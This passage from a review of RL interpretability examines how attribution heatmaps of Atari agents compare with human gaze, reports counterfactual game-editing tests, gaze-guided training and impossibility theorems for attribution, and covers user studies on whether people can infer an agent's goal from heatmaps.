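People often look near the middle of a screen, and Guo and colleagues did not control for that. Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, did so in a related experiment. They trained a network to select small parts of a frame that were enough to predict the player's next action, once on human play and once on a trained agent's play. They measured how much predicted gaze each selection covered, on a scale where random selection scores 1.

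The selections from human play had an average similarity score of 3.75 and those from agents 3.25, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.065). These scores are hard to interpret without the baseline of a fixed spot in the middle of the screen, which scored 2.92 even though its position has nothing to do with the game. In the driving game Enduro, the fixed spot scored 5.05, well above the 3.36 for the human selections. A bias toward the centre cannot explain all of the similarity, however, since in Freeway the fixed spot scored only 1.68 and the human selections 5.57.

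*Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) used a measure that corrects for centre bias. The researchers added a layer to PPO agents that multiplies the features at each screen position by a learned weight. These weights serve as the map, so no separate attribution method is needed. The researchers then tested whether a map ranked the points where a player looked in one frame above points where players looked in other frames. On this test, a map that always marks the centre scores 0.5, which is chance.

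They built a coarse version and a fine one:

| Game | Gaze score, coarse | Gaze score, fine | Game score, coarse | Game score, fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.53 | 0.70 | 624 | 532 |
| Enduro | 0.53 | 0.58 | 5,094 | 2,114 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.52 | 0.61 | 5,421 | 4,977 |
| Seaquest | 0.45 | 0.69 | 2,440 | 1,368 |
| Space Invaders | 0.66 | 0.42 | 9,359 | 1,549 |

Nikulin and colleagues report that all their models beat chance, but by this measure each version scored below chance in one game. In the first four games, the fine version matched human gaze better than the other version but played worse. The two networks also differ in other ways, and the fine version's gaze scores varied a lot between training runs. Even so, the link between human-like maps and high scores does not seem to hold when the network's design changes.

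### Agents that look further ahead

Guo and colleagues also varied the discount factor γ. A reward counts for a tenth of its value when it is 22 decisions away with γ at 0.9, 229 decisions away with the usual 0.99, and about 23,000 decisions away with 0.9999.

On average, the maps were most human-like when agents were trained with a discount factor of 0.9. The most human-like setting was lower in Frostbite and Seaquest, and it was 0.99 in Montezuma's Revenge. In Breakout, agents trained with 0.9 relied mainly on the ball, while those trained with 0.9999 relied on the displays at the edge of the screen. Seaquest agents with a high discount factor relied on the oxygen gauge even when an enemy was approaching.

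The shorter horizon also raised the score by 15 per cent in Seaquest and 18 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with a discount factor of 0.99. Guo and colleagues suggest that a slightly shorter horizon helps an agent deal with the most urgent object.

The lower similarity at high discount factors can arise even if those agents valued the same things people do. A person playing Seaquest knows that the oxygen will run out, but remembers roughly how much is left and checks the gauge only now and then, so the gauge hardly appears in a gaze map. An agent whose only memory is four stacked frames has to read the gauge from the screen every time it needs to know the oxygen level.

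### Frames just before a lost life

An agent can lose a life because it missed something or because it made a bad decision about something it had detected. Guo and colleagues used human gaze maps to distinguish the two. They collected 100 frames from just before a lost life in each game except Freeway, where the agents played almost perfectly, and checked whether the agent's heatmap was more or less similar to human gaze on these frames than on ordinary ones.

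In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents' maps became less human-like before the agents lost a life. In one example, the human gaze map highlighted an enemy that the agent's map left out. The researchers concluded that these agents had a perception problem. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps became more human-like before a lost life. One Ms. Pac-Man agent relied on its own character and the nearby ghost, where a person would look, and then ran into the ghost. The researchers attributed such failures to poor decisions.

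This is a sensible way to sort failures for closer study, but the diagnosis has weaknesses. The Montezuma agents never scored a point, so losing a life didn't reduce their reward, and training gave them no reason to respond to enemies. Their maps may reflect a lack of reward rather than a game that is hard to read visually. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost is always next to the character just before a collision. Any two maps that mark both will overlap more when the two objects are close together, even if the agent hasn't changed. The bad decision may also have come much earlier, since by the last frame it may be too late to escape.

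A better test would use frames from a second or two earlier, when some action could still save the life, and match them with safe frames in which the objects are equally close.

### Late-game frames the agents had never reached

The researchers ran a similar comparison on frames from games in which people scored higher than any agent had. Similarity dropped in Frostbite and Montezuma's Revenge, where these frames contained objects new to the agents. In Frostbite, people looked at a polar bear that the agents had never encountered. In one Montezuma's Revenge frame, the agent relied on a familiar ladder instead of an unfamiliar enemy.

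In Breakout, the correlation fell but the divergence barely changed, which shows why two measures are useful. Guo and colleagues think the agents still relied on the ball and paddle but also relied more on unfamiliar patterns of bricks, which only the correlation penalises. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, similarity rose. The late stages of these games have more and faster enemies but no new kinds of object, and the researchers suspect similarity rose because the frames resemble the dangerous ones before a lost life.

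### What people use without looking

Gaze shows only where players look (overt attention), not what they see at the edge of their vision or remember. In Enduro, players mostly look at the road far ahead and seldom at their own car, although they need to know where it is.

Krauss and Yairi measured how much this matters by training agents that received only the 16 per cent of the picture where people were most likely to look. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an agent with the full picture scores 1, these agents averaged 0.52. Agents that received an equally small part, selected because it predicted human actions, averaged 1.10, about the same as with the full picture. Where people look is therefore a poor guide to everything a player needs. (The comparison isn't perfect, because the gaze mask was all-or-nothing while the other mask allowed intermediate values.)

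Similar maps can also come from different behaviour, as Lorenz and colleagues' agent shows. It sees only one of 25 patches of the screen at a time and chooses both where to look next and what to do. Early in Seaquest, the combined map of where it looked was much like the human one, but it looked at things in a different order and often missed approaching enemies. It averaged 68 points at best, while the best human player in Atari-HEAD scored 64,710 in 15 minutes.

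A gaze comparison would probably also have missed the Video Pinball agent that nudges the table and the Pong agents that follow the opponent's paddle, because their maps mark objects that a good player would watch.

Comparing the agent's heatmap with human gaze can help researchers decide which frames to examine. Guo and colleagues recommend finding frames where the two differ, forming an explanation, and testing it by changing the game. Many of these differences will be harmless, arising only because the person relied on memory. The gaze recordings also reflect the habits of only four players.

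### Training agents toward human gaze

If agents with human-like maps tend to score higher, making the maps more human-like might improve play. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2019 that agents trained to imitate human players scored 115 per cent more on average when they also received predicted gaze. But about half of that average, taken over 20 games, comes from Breakout, where the score rose by 1,138 per cent.

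Later results are more modest. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, trained imitation agents on 15 Atari games with a loss that has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{gaze}}$$

The first part of the loss penalises wrong actions. The second, weighted by λ, penalises differences between the recorded gaze and the activity in the last convolutional layer. The agents need gaze data only during training. On average, they scored 13.0 per cent more than agents trained by plain imitation, while the 2019 method, retested on the same games, gained 3.5 per cent. Plain imitation had worked badly on the Atari-HEAD dataset, possibly because its players had not played well enough, so Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded their own players.

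They also tested a version of the games that displayed the player's previous action on the screen during training. Players tend to repeat actions, so an imitating agent can learn to copy the display instead of playing. In this version, the gain from gaze was 27.1 per cent. A rival method, which uses no gaze and hides random objects during training, gained 13.0 per cent in the normal games, matching gaze, but only 11.3 per cent with the misleading display. Gaze therefore seems most useful when the screen contains a misleading cue.

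Human attention data can help or hurt an agent, depending on how training uses it. *ViSaRL* (Liang, Thomason and Bıyık, 2024) tested this with simulated robot arms. People clicked on the important parts of sample images, and a network learned to predict their choices. Reinforcement-learning agents that received the predictions as an extra input channel succeeded in 58 per cent of trials, compared with 46 per cent for agents given ordinary images. Using the predictions to dim the rest of the image instead lowered success to 36 per cent.

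*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit with real robots that learn from human demonstrations. The researchers recorded where operators looked while steering a robot. They then used the same Kullback–Leibler divergence to penalise the policy when its attention layer put too little attention on those places. Average success over 18 tasks rose from 48.1 to 58.6 per cent. On six of the tasks they varied the penalty's weight. A very small weight raised success from 59.5 to 73.5 per cent, a weight ten times larger gave 58.0 per cent, and a very large one gave 38.0 per cent.

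They also replaced the recorded gaze with other targets. A spot in the centre of the image gave 55.5 per cent, worse than no target, and gaze predicted by a general-purpose model gave 67.2 per cent. The benefit therefore came from where these operators looked during these tasks, not just from making the policy concentrate on fewer places.

A robot can also receive a gaze cue while it works. *Gaze Prompts* (2026) drew a crosshair on the robot's camera image at the predicted gaze point. The policy with the crosshair succeeded in 72 per cent of trials at one task, compared with 60 per cent for a policy that used gaze only in training. Removing the crosshair lowered success to 58 per cent, but with 50 trials in that test, the drop could be due to chance.

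*Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) shows most clearly that a model can attend less like a human without performing worse. It compared two models that answer questions about images, one trained on real human gaze and the other on gaze shuffled between images so that it no longer matched what they showed. Agreement with human gaze was 1.04 bits per fixation with real gaze and 0.01 with shuffled gaze, but accuracy was almost the same, at 55.9 and 55.8 per cent.

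Gaze training also prevents developers from using the comparison as an independent check. An agent rewarded for having a human-like map may produce one while still deciding in some other way.

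## Testing a heatmap's story by changing the game

Comparing an agent's map with human gaze can suggest what the agent is doing, but only an experiment can show whether that explanation is right. As attribution maps of game agents became popular, few researchers ran such experiments. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers that cited the main methods for making these maps, and in 11 of them found 46 claims that used a map as evidence of how an agent worked.

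### Forty-six claims and three experiments

All 46 claims were based on reading the bright areas of the map as the agent's focus. Forty (87 per cent) also explained the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experiment.

Two of the three cases come from Annasamy and Sycara (2019). They suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent passed it without eating it. They also turned a triangular formation of aliens in Space Invaders upside down. The agent kept shooting from the left, as it had in training, and failed to clear them. In the third case, Rupprecht and colleagues (2018) suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for oxygen. They ran more games and found that it died mainly from suffocation, not from hitting enemies.

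Counting by claims slightly exaggerates how rare testing is, because 17 of the 46 claims come from a single paper by Yang and colleagues (2018), who tested none of them. Still, only 2 of the 11 papers included a test. The survey did not cover LRP, so it leaves out Lapuschkin and colleagues' claims about Breakout and Video Pinball.

Atrey and colleagues were most troubled by claims that no experiment could disprove. Zahavy and colleagues (2016), for example, wrote that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. An experiment could show that the agent shoots at divers, but it is unclear what result would rule out a misunderstanding. Yang and colleagues wrote that a racing agent "celebrates in advance" when only 13 cars are left to pass, but their map showed only that attribution had moved from the cars to the counter.

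### Why blurring a brick differs from removing it

A game program keeps a *state*, such as the positions of the ball and paddle and the list of remaining bricks, and draws each picture from it. Blurring part of the picture doesn't change the state, and it often produces a picture the game could never draw, such as one with a half-faded Breakout brick. The network has not trained on such pictures, so it may respond differently to a blurred brick than to a missing one.

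This objection applies to perturbation maps. LRP does not alter the picture, and gradients concern only tiny changes to it. But Atrey and colleagues raise a second problem that affects every method. A map scores pixels, while the explanations are about things like tunnels and aiming, and the same pixels can fit several of them.

They distinguish three kinds of change that a researcher can make:

| Kind of change | Picture | Game state | Concept under test | Example |
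|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | changes | stays the same | stays the same | adding noise to the pixels |
| Semantics-preserving | changes | changes | stays the same | mirroring the board |
| Fat-hand | changes | changes | changes | teleporting the player elsewhere |

In research on cause and effect, a "fat-hand" intervention is one that alters more than the researcher intended. Whether an intervention is fat-handed depends on the claim being tested. For example, sliding the Breakout wall sideways preserves the tunnel but changes its distance from the ball. This is a fair test of claims about tunnels in general, but a poor test of claims about tunnels near the ball.

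### A template for claims that can fail

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every claim in the same form:

*The objects X are salient (strongly marked on the map), so the agent has learned the representation R, which results in the behaviour B.*

A claim in this form makes a prediction. If the agent really has learned R, a change to the game that preserves the concept should leave the map's marking of X much as it was. The researchers tested three claims this way:

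| | Breakout tunnel | Amidar score | Amidar enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salient objects | the bricks | the displayed score | the enemies |
| Learned representation | a partly finished tunnel | the score as a guide to the route | which enemies are close |
| Resulting behaviour | steering the ball toward the tunnel | taking similar paths in each game | avoiding collisions |
| What the researchers changed | positions of the wall, ball and paddle | the displayed score | an enemy's distance from the player |
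| What they measured | the map | the map and the reward | the map |

Amidar resembles Pac-Man. The player has to cover a grid of passages while avoiding enemies.

The researchers changed the state using software from *ToyBox* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018), which provides rewritten Atari games that a researcher can pause, edit and resume. After an edit, the game draws its picture from the new state. The games aren't exact copies because the original source code is not available.

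All three studies used A2C agents with the standard Atari network. The researchers made gradient maps, blur-based perturbation maps and *object maps*. To make an object map, they painted over a whole object in the background colour and measured how much the network's output changed.

### Shifted and mirrored bricks in Breakout

The Breakout study began with a frame in which the map strongly marked a partly finished tunnel. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the map should have marked the tunnel wherever the researchers put it.

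When the researchers slid the bricks to the left, the attribution on the tunnel became weaker, and when they slid them to the right, it became stronger. The paddle was on the right, so its distance from the tunnel might have explained this. To test that, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not return. It also did not return when they mirrored the bricks alone, or the bricks, ball and paddle together. They concluded that the strong attribution depended heavily on the tunnel's position on the screen.

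This is unsurprising because the network's fully connected layer has separate weights for each of the 49 positions in the last set of feature maps, so what it learns about a tunnel on the right does not automatically apply to one on the left. An agent that always digs in the same place also gets little practice with tunnels elsewhere.

The mirrored boards are better evidence than the shifted wall, because sliding the wall by less than a full brick would produce a layout that Breakout never draws. But the published result rests on a small number of edited frames and concerns only the map. Atrey and colleagues did not measure where the ball went, although the claim was that the agent steers it toward tunnels.

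### Tunnels with one brick left

Foley and colleagues had already tested that behaviour on other agents. They trained two agents with PPO, one for 10 million steps and one for 50 million. For each of the 108 bricks in the wall, they removed the other five bricks in its column, which left a tunnel blocked by a single brick. Each agent played each board 30 times (3,240 games), with one life and four minutes per game.

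An agent that aims at tunnels should break the column's last brick quickly, wherever the column is, but the median time ranged from 17 steps for some bricks to 400 for others. The agent with less training tended to send the ball to the right side of the screen, and the agent with more training tended to send it to the centre column, whatever the board looked like. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) give a fuller account of the software in *Toybox*. They point out that a general tunnelling skill should produce a roughly symmetrical pattern of times across the wall, and they found no such pattern.

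The longer-trained agent averaged 777 of a possible 864 points, and both agents could return balls launched at angles they had probably never seen in training. They had learned to catch the ball flexibly but not to aim it that way.

A Breakout agent with a fixed habit will still dig tunnels, because the bricks disappear first wherever the ball keeps landing. Someone watching a normal game could easily mistake this habit for a plan. Nikulin and colleagues had suspected that one of their agents had no concept of a tunnel and just struck where it had managed to strike before.

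### False scores in Amidar

The Amidar agent's maps marked the displayed score about as strongly as the player's own character. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent could use the score as a kind of clock that shows how far along its usual route it is. Atrey and colleagues tested this idea by displaying false scores in four ways:

- resetting the score to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- changing it to a random number between 1 and 200 every 5 to 20 steps
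- fixing it at one number between 0 and 200 for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and lowering it by 1 to 20 at every step

They averaged 50 runs of 1,000 steps for each version. The agent earned less reward, usually because it died early, and the size of the drop differed between the four versions. But the attribution on the score followed almost the same course as in the normal game. Differences in reward correlated only weakly with differences in attribution, with coefficients from 0.04 to 0.27 for the object maps. Even at 0.27, one accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation in the other.

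(The text of the paper calls these correlations insignificant for all but one version, but according to its table three of the four were significant. The p-values mean little either way, because neighbouring steps of a game are not independent. The researchers also set the attribution to zero once an agent had died, which could produce some correlation by itself.)

Atrey and colleagues conclude that the map does not determine the behaviour, since nearly the same map went with quite different results. This is right, but the study also partly supports the map, because the map marked the score as important and false scores did harm the agent's play. An agent that reads the score at every step will depend on it just as much when the score is wrong, so there was little reason to expect the attribution to fall. However, the map did not show how the agent used the score.

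The false scores also have a weakness. The score never falls in a normal game, so a score that counts down from 3,000 is as unlike the network's training data as a blurred brick is. Editing the game state always produces a picture that the program can draw, but an agent may not be able to reach that situation by playing.

### Moving the enemies in Amidar

Enemies seemed to the researchers to be marked more strongly on the maps when they were close to the player. Before changing the game, the researchers checked this on 1,000 frames of ordinary play. With object maps, only one of the five enemies showed a clear relation in the expected direction, and it was weak (a correlation of −0.28 between distance and attribution). The paper gives a similar correlation, −0.298, for a second enemy, but the p-value reported with it fits −0.03, so −0.298 is probably a misprint.

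They then moved enemies closer to the player or farther away. The correlations for the five enemies ranged from −0.06 to 0.04 and none was significant, so the impression was wrong, at least for the object maps.

The results for the blur-based maps were more complicated than the paper's summary suggests. In ordinary play, all five enemies had somewhat higher attribution when they were close, with correlations between distance and attribution from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, this relation nearly vanished, and only one enemy still showed a slight effect (−0.13). These maps illustrate the need for experiments better than the object maps do, because the recordings contained a real pattern that mostly disappeared when the researchers tested it.

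There are two reasons for caution. The p-values imply that the researchers had only about 110 to 150 altered frames for most of the enemies, too few to rule out a weak effect. According to Tosch and colleagues, the enemies also appear to follow fixed loops, so if a researcher moves an enemy, it jumps back to its loop at the next step. An agent could avoid such enemies through timing alone, without responding to how close they are. ToyBox can replace them with enemies that move at random or chase the player, and counting collisions in those versions would test directly whether the agent avoids enemies.

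### What remains of the 2019 tunnel finding

The Breakout results seem to conflict with those of Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), who found that relevance on the tunnel rose during training and interpreted this as the agent developing a strategy. But the two studies used different training algorithms (DQN and A2C) and different kinds of map. Lapuschkin and colleagues also averaged their curves over hundreds of frames, while Atrey and colleagues edited only a few.

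The findings are compatible if the 2019 result is read narrowly. The tunnel curves covered only the two outermost columns of bricks, so they support the claim that trained networks came to rely on gaps at the edges of the wall, but provide no evidence about gaps in the middle. Because the curves combine the two edges, they also don't show whether any network responded to both. The agent whose play the researchers described in detail dug on the left.

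None of these experiments supports the much stronger claim that an agent has a general concept of a tunnel. Atrey and colleagues found evidence against it in an A2C agent's maps, and Foley and colleagues found evidence against it in the play of two PPO agents. Nobody has run either test on the 2019 networks. Doing so would take little work. Researchers could mirror the same fixed frames, or add a gap in a middle column, and compute the relevance again. They could then use boards with one brick left to test whether a DQN agent aims for any gap or just for its usual one.

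### The five-part reply

Beylier and colleagues cite the survey's 7 per cent figure and present their method partly as a reply to it. The method has five parts, and each answers a different objection:

| Part | Objection it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the scores for each object | people pick a few maps and see what they expect | people still choose which objects to track |
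| Compare agents under controlled conditions | large or bright objects attract high scores | how the agent uses the object |
| Link the maps to behaviour | an object can be marked without affecting play | whether the test changed only what it was meant to |
| Follow the maps through training on fixed frames | a map may reflect the picture and not the learned weights | whether a shift in the map caused a change in play |
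| Repeat with other kinds of map | the result may come from one method | errors that several methods share |

The third part is the direct answer to Atrey and colleagues. The two-ball test is the stronger of the group's two main behavioural tests because it changed the game state, making agents choose between balls that the researchers had placed. Recolouring the bricks is closer to a distortion, because nothing in the game moves. The control, which recoloured the score display, makes it less likely that the agents failed just because the screen looked strange, but it does not show what they used the bricks for. The group ran no comparable test for Pong, Space Invaders or Ms. Pac-Man, so their profiles for those games remain descriptions.

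Repeating an analysis with other kinds of attribution map may not expose a wrong explanation of what an agent is doing. Atrey and colleagues used three kinds of map on the false scores in Amidar and found similar trends, so comparing the maps would not have revealed the mismatch between them and the agent's play.

The five parts also do not require researchers to state in advance what result would prove them wrong, which is the template's main purpose. The two could easily be combined. For DQN in Breakout, the claim might be that the bricks are salient because the network has learned particular patterns of brightness in the wall, so its play will collapse if the brightness changes but not if researchers rearrange the bricks. Beylier and colleagues tested the first half of that prediction. Testing the second half would show whether the network relies on the bricks' brightness or their layout.

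### Impossibility results

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some attribution methods cannot be trusted to show how a network would respond to a change in its input. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if the scores Φ of all the inputs add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output for some reference inputs X, such as a black picture:

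$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

An attribution method is *linear* if, whenever the output is a sum of functions that each depend on one input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties.

An invented example with a single pixel shows the problem. The pixel has a brightness of 0.5, and the black reference has a brightness of 0. Completeness requires the pixel's score to equal the output at 0.5 minus the output at 0.

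| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Pixel's score | Effect of a small change at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rises to 1 by brightness 0.4, then stays flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| B: output is twice the brightness | 0 | 1 | 1 | output changes |
| C: output is always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |

Networks A and B get the same score but respond differently to a small change, while A and C respond identically but get different scores. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such cases exist for any input and any pair of behaviours, provided that the networks can represent simple functions made of straight segments. For any test based only on the scores,

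$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Here sensitivity is how often the test detects a behaviour that is present, and specificity is how often it correctly reports that a behaviour is absent, both for the networks on which the test does worst. Flipping a coin does equally well, scoring 0.5 on each.

The theorem does not cover the maps in the game studies. Bilodeau and colleagues say it excludes SmoothGrad, and they prove that the plain gradient works for sufficiently small changes. Blur-based and object maps measure separate changes that need not add up to a particular total, so they lack the completeness the theorem requires.

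LRP comes closest, because its scores add up to the output, but it doesn't subtract a reference. The positive-only form used for the Atari agents is also not linear. Suppose an output of 2 is the sum of 3 from one pixel and −1 from another. A linear method would give the first pixel 3, the score it would get alone, but positive-only LRP gives it 2 and the other pixel 0.

A method that falls outside the theorem can still be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues explain part of the problem by noting that dividing up a total is a different task from predicting the effect of a change, and LRP also divides up a total. In their experiments with small convolutional networks on three sets of images, gradients and SmoothGrad did about as badly as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. All four were close to chance at identifying whether brightening a pixel would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive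 to that pixel at all. The experiments did not include LRP and tested only single pixels, so scores added up over a whole paddle might do better.

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the network on many changed inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would give a more than 90 per cent chance of detecting a network's response to changes of 5 per cent in ten pixels, as long as the output cannot jump too sharply. An Atari agent makes that many decisions in about 22 minutes of play. Foley and colleagues' tests on the boards with one brick left use the same approach on a whole game, and they required no attribution map.

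## Whether people can tell an agent's goal from its heatmaps

Researchers sometimes use heatmaps to infer an agent's goal as well as what it responds to. Inferring the goal takes an extra step, because a heatmap shows which inputs affected one decision but not which outcome the agent's training rewarded.

### Opposite goals, same map

In Ms. Pac-Man, an agent that earns reward for staying alive needs to know where the ghosts are so that it can get away from them. An agent that earns reward for dying needs to know so that it can run into them. In this invented example, the character is in a corridor with a ghost on the left and can move only left or right:

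| | Agent trained to survive | Agent trained to die |
|---|---|---|
| Q-values with the ghost visible (left, right) | 1, 3 | −1, −3 |
| Chosen move | right | left |
| Q-values with the ghost covered (left, right) | 3, 3 | −3, −3 |
| Probability of the chosen move, before and after covering | 0.88, 0.50 | 0.88, 0.50 |
| SARFA score of the ghost | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Covering the ghost makes both agents indifferent between the two moves, so SARFA, which isolates what matters to the chosen action, gives the ghost the same score for both agents. The map doesn't show that the agents move in different directions.

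A map that showed whether each attribution was positive or negative could do better. If it explained the agent's estimate of how good its situation is, a nearby ghost would lower the first agent's estimate and raise the second's. But the map might not distinguish the surviving agent from one that earns points only for eating dots, which also avoids ghosts because dying would stop it from eating more.

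### Reliance, strategy, goal and intent

Claims about what an agent is doing fall into four kinds, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Meaning | Example in Ms. Pac-Man | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | an input affects the agent's decisions | the ghosts' positions change its moves | a map, and a test that moves or removes the ghosts |
| Strategy | the agent has a regular way of playing | it waits beside an energy pill until ghosts come close | many recorded games, and boards set up to check the pattern |
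| Goal | its behaviour tends toward one outcome in many situations | it pursues ghosts and ignores dots | situations that separate outcomes which usually occur together |
| Intent | it chooses a move because it predicts that outcome | it takes the pill because it predicts eating a ghost | a prediction of the outcome inside the network, and proof that altering the prediction alters the move |

People also use "goal" for the reward function an agent trained on, which may differ from what it learned to pursue. The CoinRun agents, for example, got a reward only for reaching the coin but learned to run to the end of the level. In most user studies, people predict an agent's next action. The few studies that test whether people understand its goal treat the reward function as the goal, because the researchers chose it and so know the right answer.

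Claims about intent are the hardest to support. A DQN agent's Q-value for a move is a single number that doesn't indicate which events would bring the expected reward. The hidden layers might still represent those events, but a heatmap of the screen wouldn't show whether they do.

### One hundred people and four Ms. Pac-Man agents

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested directly whether people can name an agent's goal. They trained four DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man for 10 million steps each, with the same type of network but different rewards:

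- **Eat dots:** 1 for each dot.
- **Pills and ghosts:** 1 for each energy pill, and 1 for each ghost the agent eats while the ghosts are blue.
- **Survive:** 0.5 for each step the agent stays alive.
- **Lose a life:** −0.5 for each step the agent stays alive.

The researchers recruited 100 people through a survey website. Each person answered 16 questions, four for each of four kinds of explanation. Every question showed a frame from the game with an explanation of one agent's decision. The participant chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing, so random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

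| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent playing from a similar position | 53.0% |
| Chart and written summary of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence describing its next move | 28.7% |
| SARFA heatmap | 22.5% |

Participants with heatmaps did about as well as they would have by guessing. They gave 91 correct answers out of 400, and guessing gives about 100, plus or minus 9. Participants with the reward summary beat chance mainly because of one goal, "lose a life". It was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus signs.

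The videos worked best, but they show only the agent's behaviour, not the inside of its network. They were also the only explanation with movement, while the heatmap was a single still image. The study therefore can't show how much of the videos' advantage came from seeing the agent act and how much from seeing more of the game.

Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making*, a doctoral thesis that reports the same survey, gives the full counts for the heatmaps. Correct answers are in bold:

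| Agent's actual goal | Answered "eat dots" | "Pills and ghosts" | "Lose a life" | "Survive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | **27** | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| Pills and ghosts | 25 | **21** | 20 | 33 |
| Lose a life | 37 | 22 | **16** | 25 |
| Survive | 23 | 33 | 16 | **27** |

For every agent, the most common answer was wrong. Towers and colleagues conclude that people consistently misread the maps because they expect a goal to depend on different features from those the network uses.

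The counts are too weak to establish this. If everyone had guessed at random, the most common answer would still have been wrong for all four agents about a third of the time. A chi-squared test of whether the answers depended on the agent gives a p-value of about 0.19, so people may have learned nothing from the maps.

The agent trained to lose a life is the best candidate for a real misreading. 37 people thought it was eating dots, and only 16 identified it correctly. However, participants were reluctant to choose "lose a life" for any agent, giving that answer only 75 times out of 400.

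A single decision may also not be enough to identify an agent's goal, even for someone who knows which move the agent made. Towers found that agents with different goals shared a best move in nine of the 20 frames. The corridor example suggests that people might do better with both the heatmap and the next move, but the survey tested the two only separately.

### Confidence without accuracy

Participants were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 heatmap answers, but only 24 per cent of those were right, compared with 25 per cent of their neutral answers. With videos, accuracy rose from 49 per cent for neutral answers to 60 per cent for very confident ones. With descriptions of the next move, the very confident answers were the least accurate, at 21 per cent.

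Participants' ratings were also a poor guide to which kind of explanation worked better. They gave heatmaps an average of 3.23 out of 5 for helping them understand the agent's goal and reward summaries 3.01, although the summaries led to more correct answers. A study that relies only on such ratings could therefore favour an explanation that doesn't work.

Some of the poor performance may come from the survey itself. Several people found the pictures too small, and the researchers did not check whether participants were still paying attention partway through. But one participant quoted in the thesis couldn't tell whether the highlights marked "places to escape to" or objects the agent was interested in, a problem that larger pictures would not solve.

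### Earlier studies asked easier questions

Heatmaps did better in the 2018 study by Greydanus and colleagues, where they seemed to help some of the 31 students choose the control agent over the hint-reading one. When asked what the hint-reading agent mainly used to make its decisions, 21 students named the ball after watching plain videos, and 21 named the hint pixels after watching videos with heatmaps.

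The students had to judge what an agent relied on, which attribution maps are designed to measure. The answer was also easy to see because the hint pixels were away from the play. No particular pixels show an agent's goal, so Towers and colleagues' participants had to infer it from highlighted objects that could have mattered for several reasons. The students could also compare two agents, while the later survey showed one agent's map at a time.

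In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) showed 124 people with no AI training an agent playing a simple strategy game. The agent chose what to attack at 14 decision points. Participants predicted each choice before seeing it, and at the end they described how the agent made decisions. These tasks fall between identifying what an agent relies on and identifying its goal.

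One group saw heatmaps, one saw *reward bars*, one saw both and one saw neither. To make the bars, the researchers trained the agent to learn a separate Q-value for each of six kinds of reward c, such as damaging an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one. The agent chose its action by the total:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

Each bar showed one part of the sum, so participants could see what the agent expected to gain or lose from each action.

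The researchers scored the descriptions mainly on four principles, such as maximising the score and attacking enemies instead of friends. The group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005). Overall, participants who saw reward bars scored significantly higher than those who did not (p = 0.012). The difference between participants who saw heatmaps and those who did not was not significant (p = 0.086).

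The reward bars were particularly useful for understanding the agent's goal. Of the 46 participants who wrote that the agent was maximising its score, 36 had seen the bars. All eight who noticed that it gave too much weight to avoiding damage to its own side had also seen them. This makes sense, because a reward bar shows the goal almost directly.

Heatmaps may have helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death. Of the 15 participants who described this change, 10 had seen heatmaps. But about half of all participants had seen them, so even if heatmaps made no difference, there would be about a 15 per cent chance that 10 or more of the 15 had seen them.

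More information did not always improve predictions. At three of the 14 decision points, people who had both explanations were the least accurate and people who had neither were the most accurate. Some of those with both tried to take everything into account, while people with neither could use a simple rule, such as expecting the agent to attack the weakest enemy. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the experiment, reported that participants who saw the bars found the task more mentally demanding than those who saw only heatmaps (p = 0.007).

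### Heatmaps added to video clips

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, put heatmaps on video, which avoids the main weakness of the later survey. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One received the normal score, one received reward only for energy pills, and one received the normal score minus 100 points each time a ghost caught it.

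The 134 online participants saw either randomly chosen clips of each agent or clips chosen to show important moments, with or without LRP heatmaps. The researchers measured a moment's importance by how much worse the agent's second-best action was than its best:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \operatorname{second\,highest}_a Q(s,a)$$

They also left out clips that looked too similar to others.

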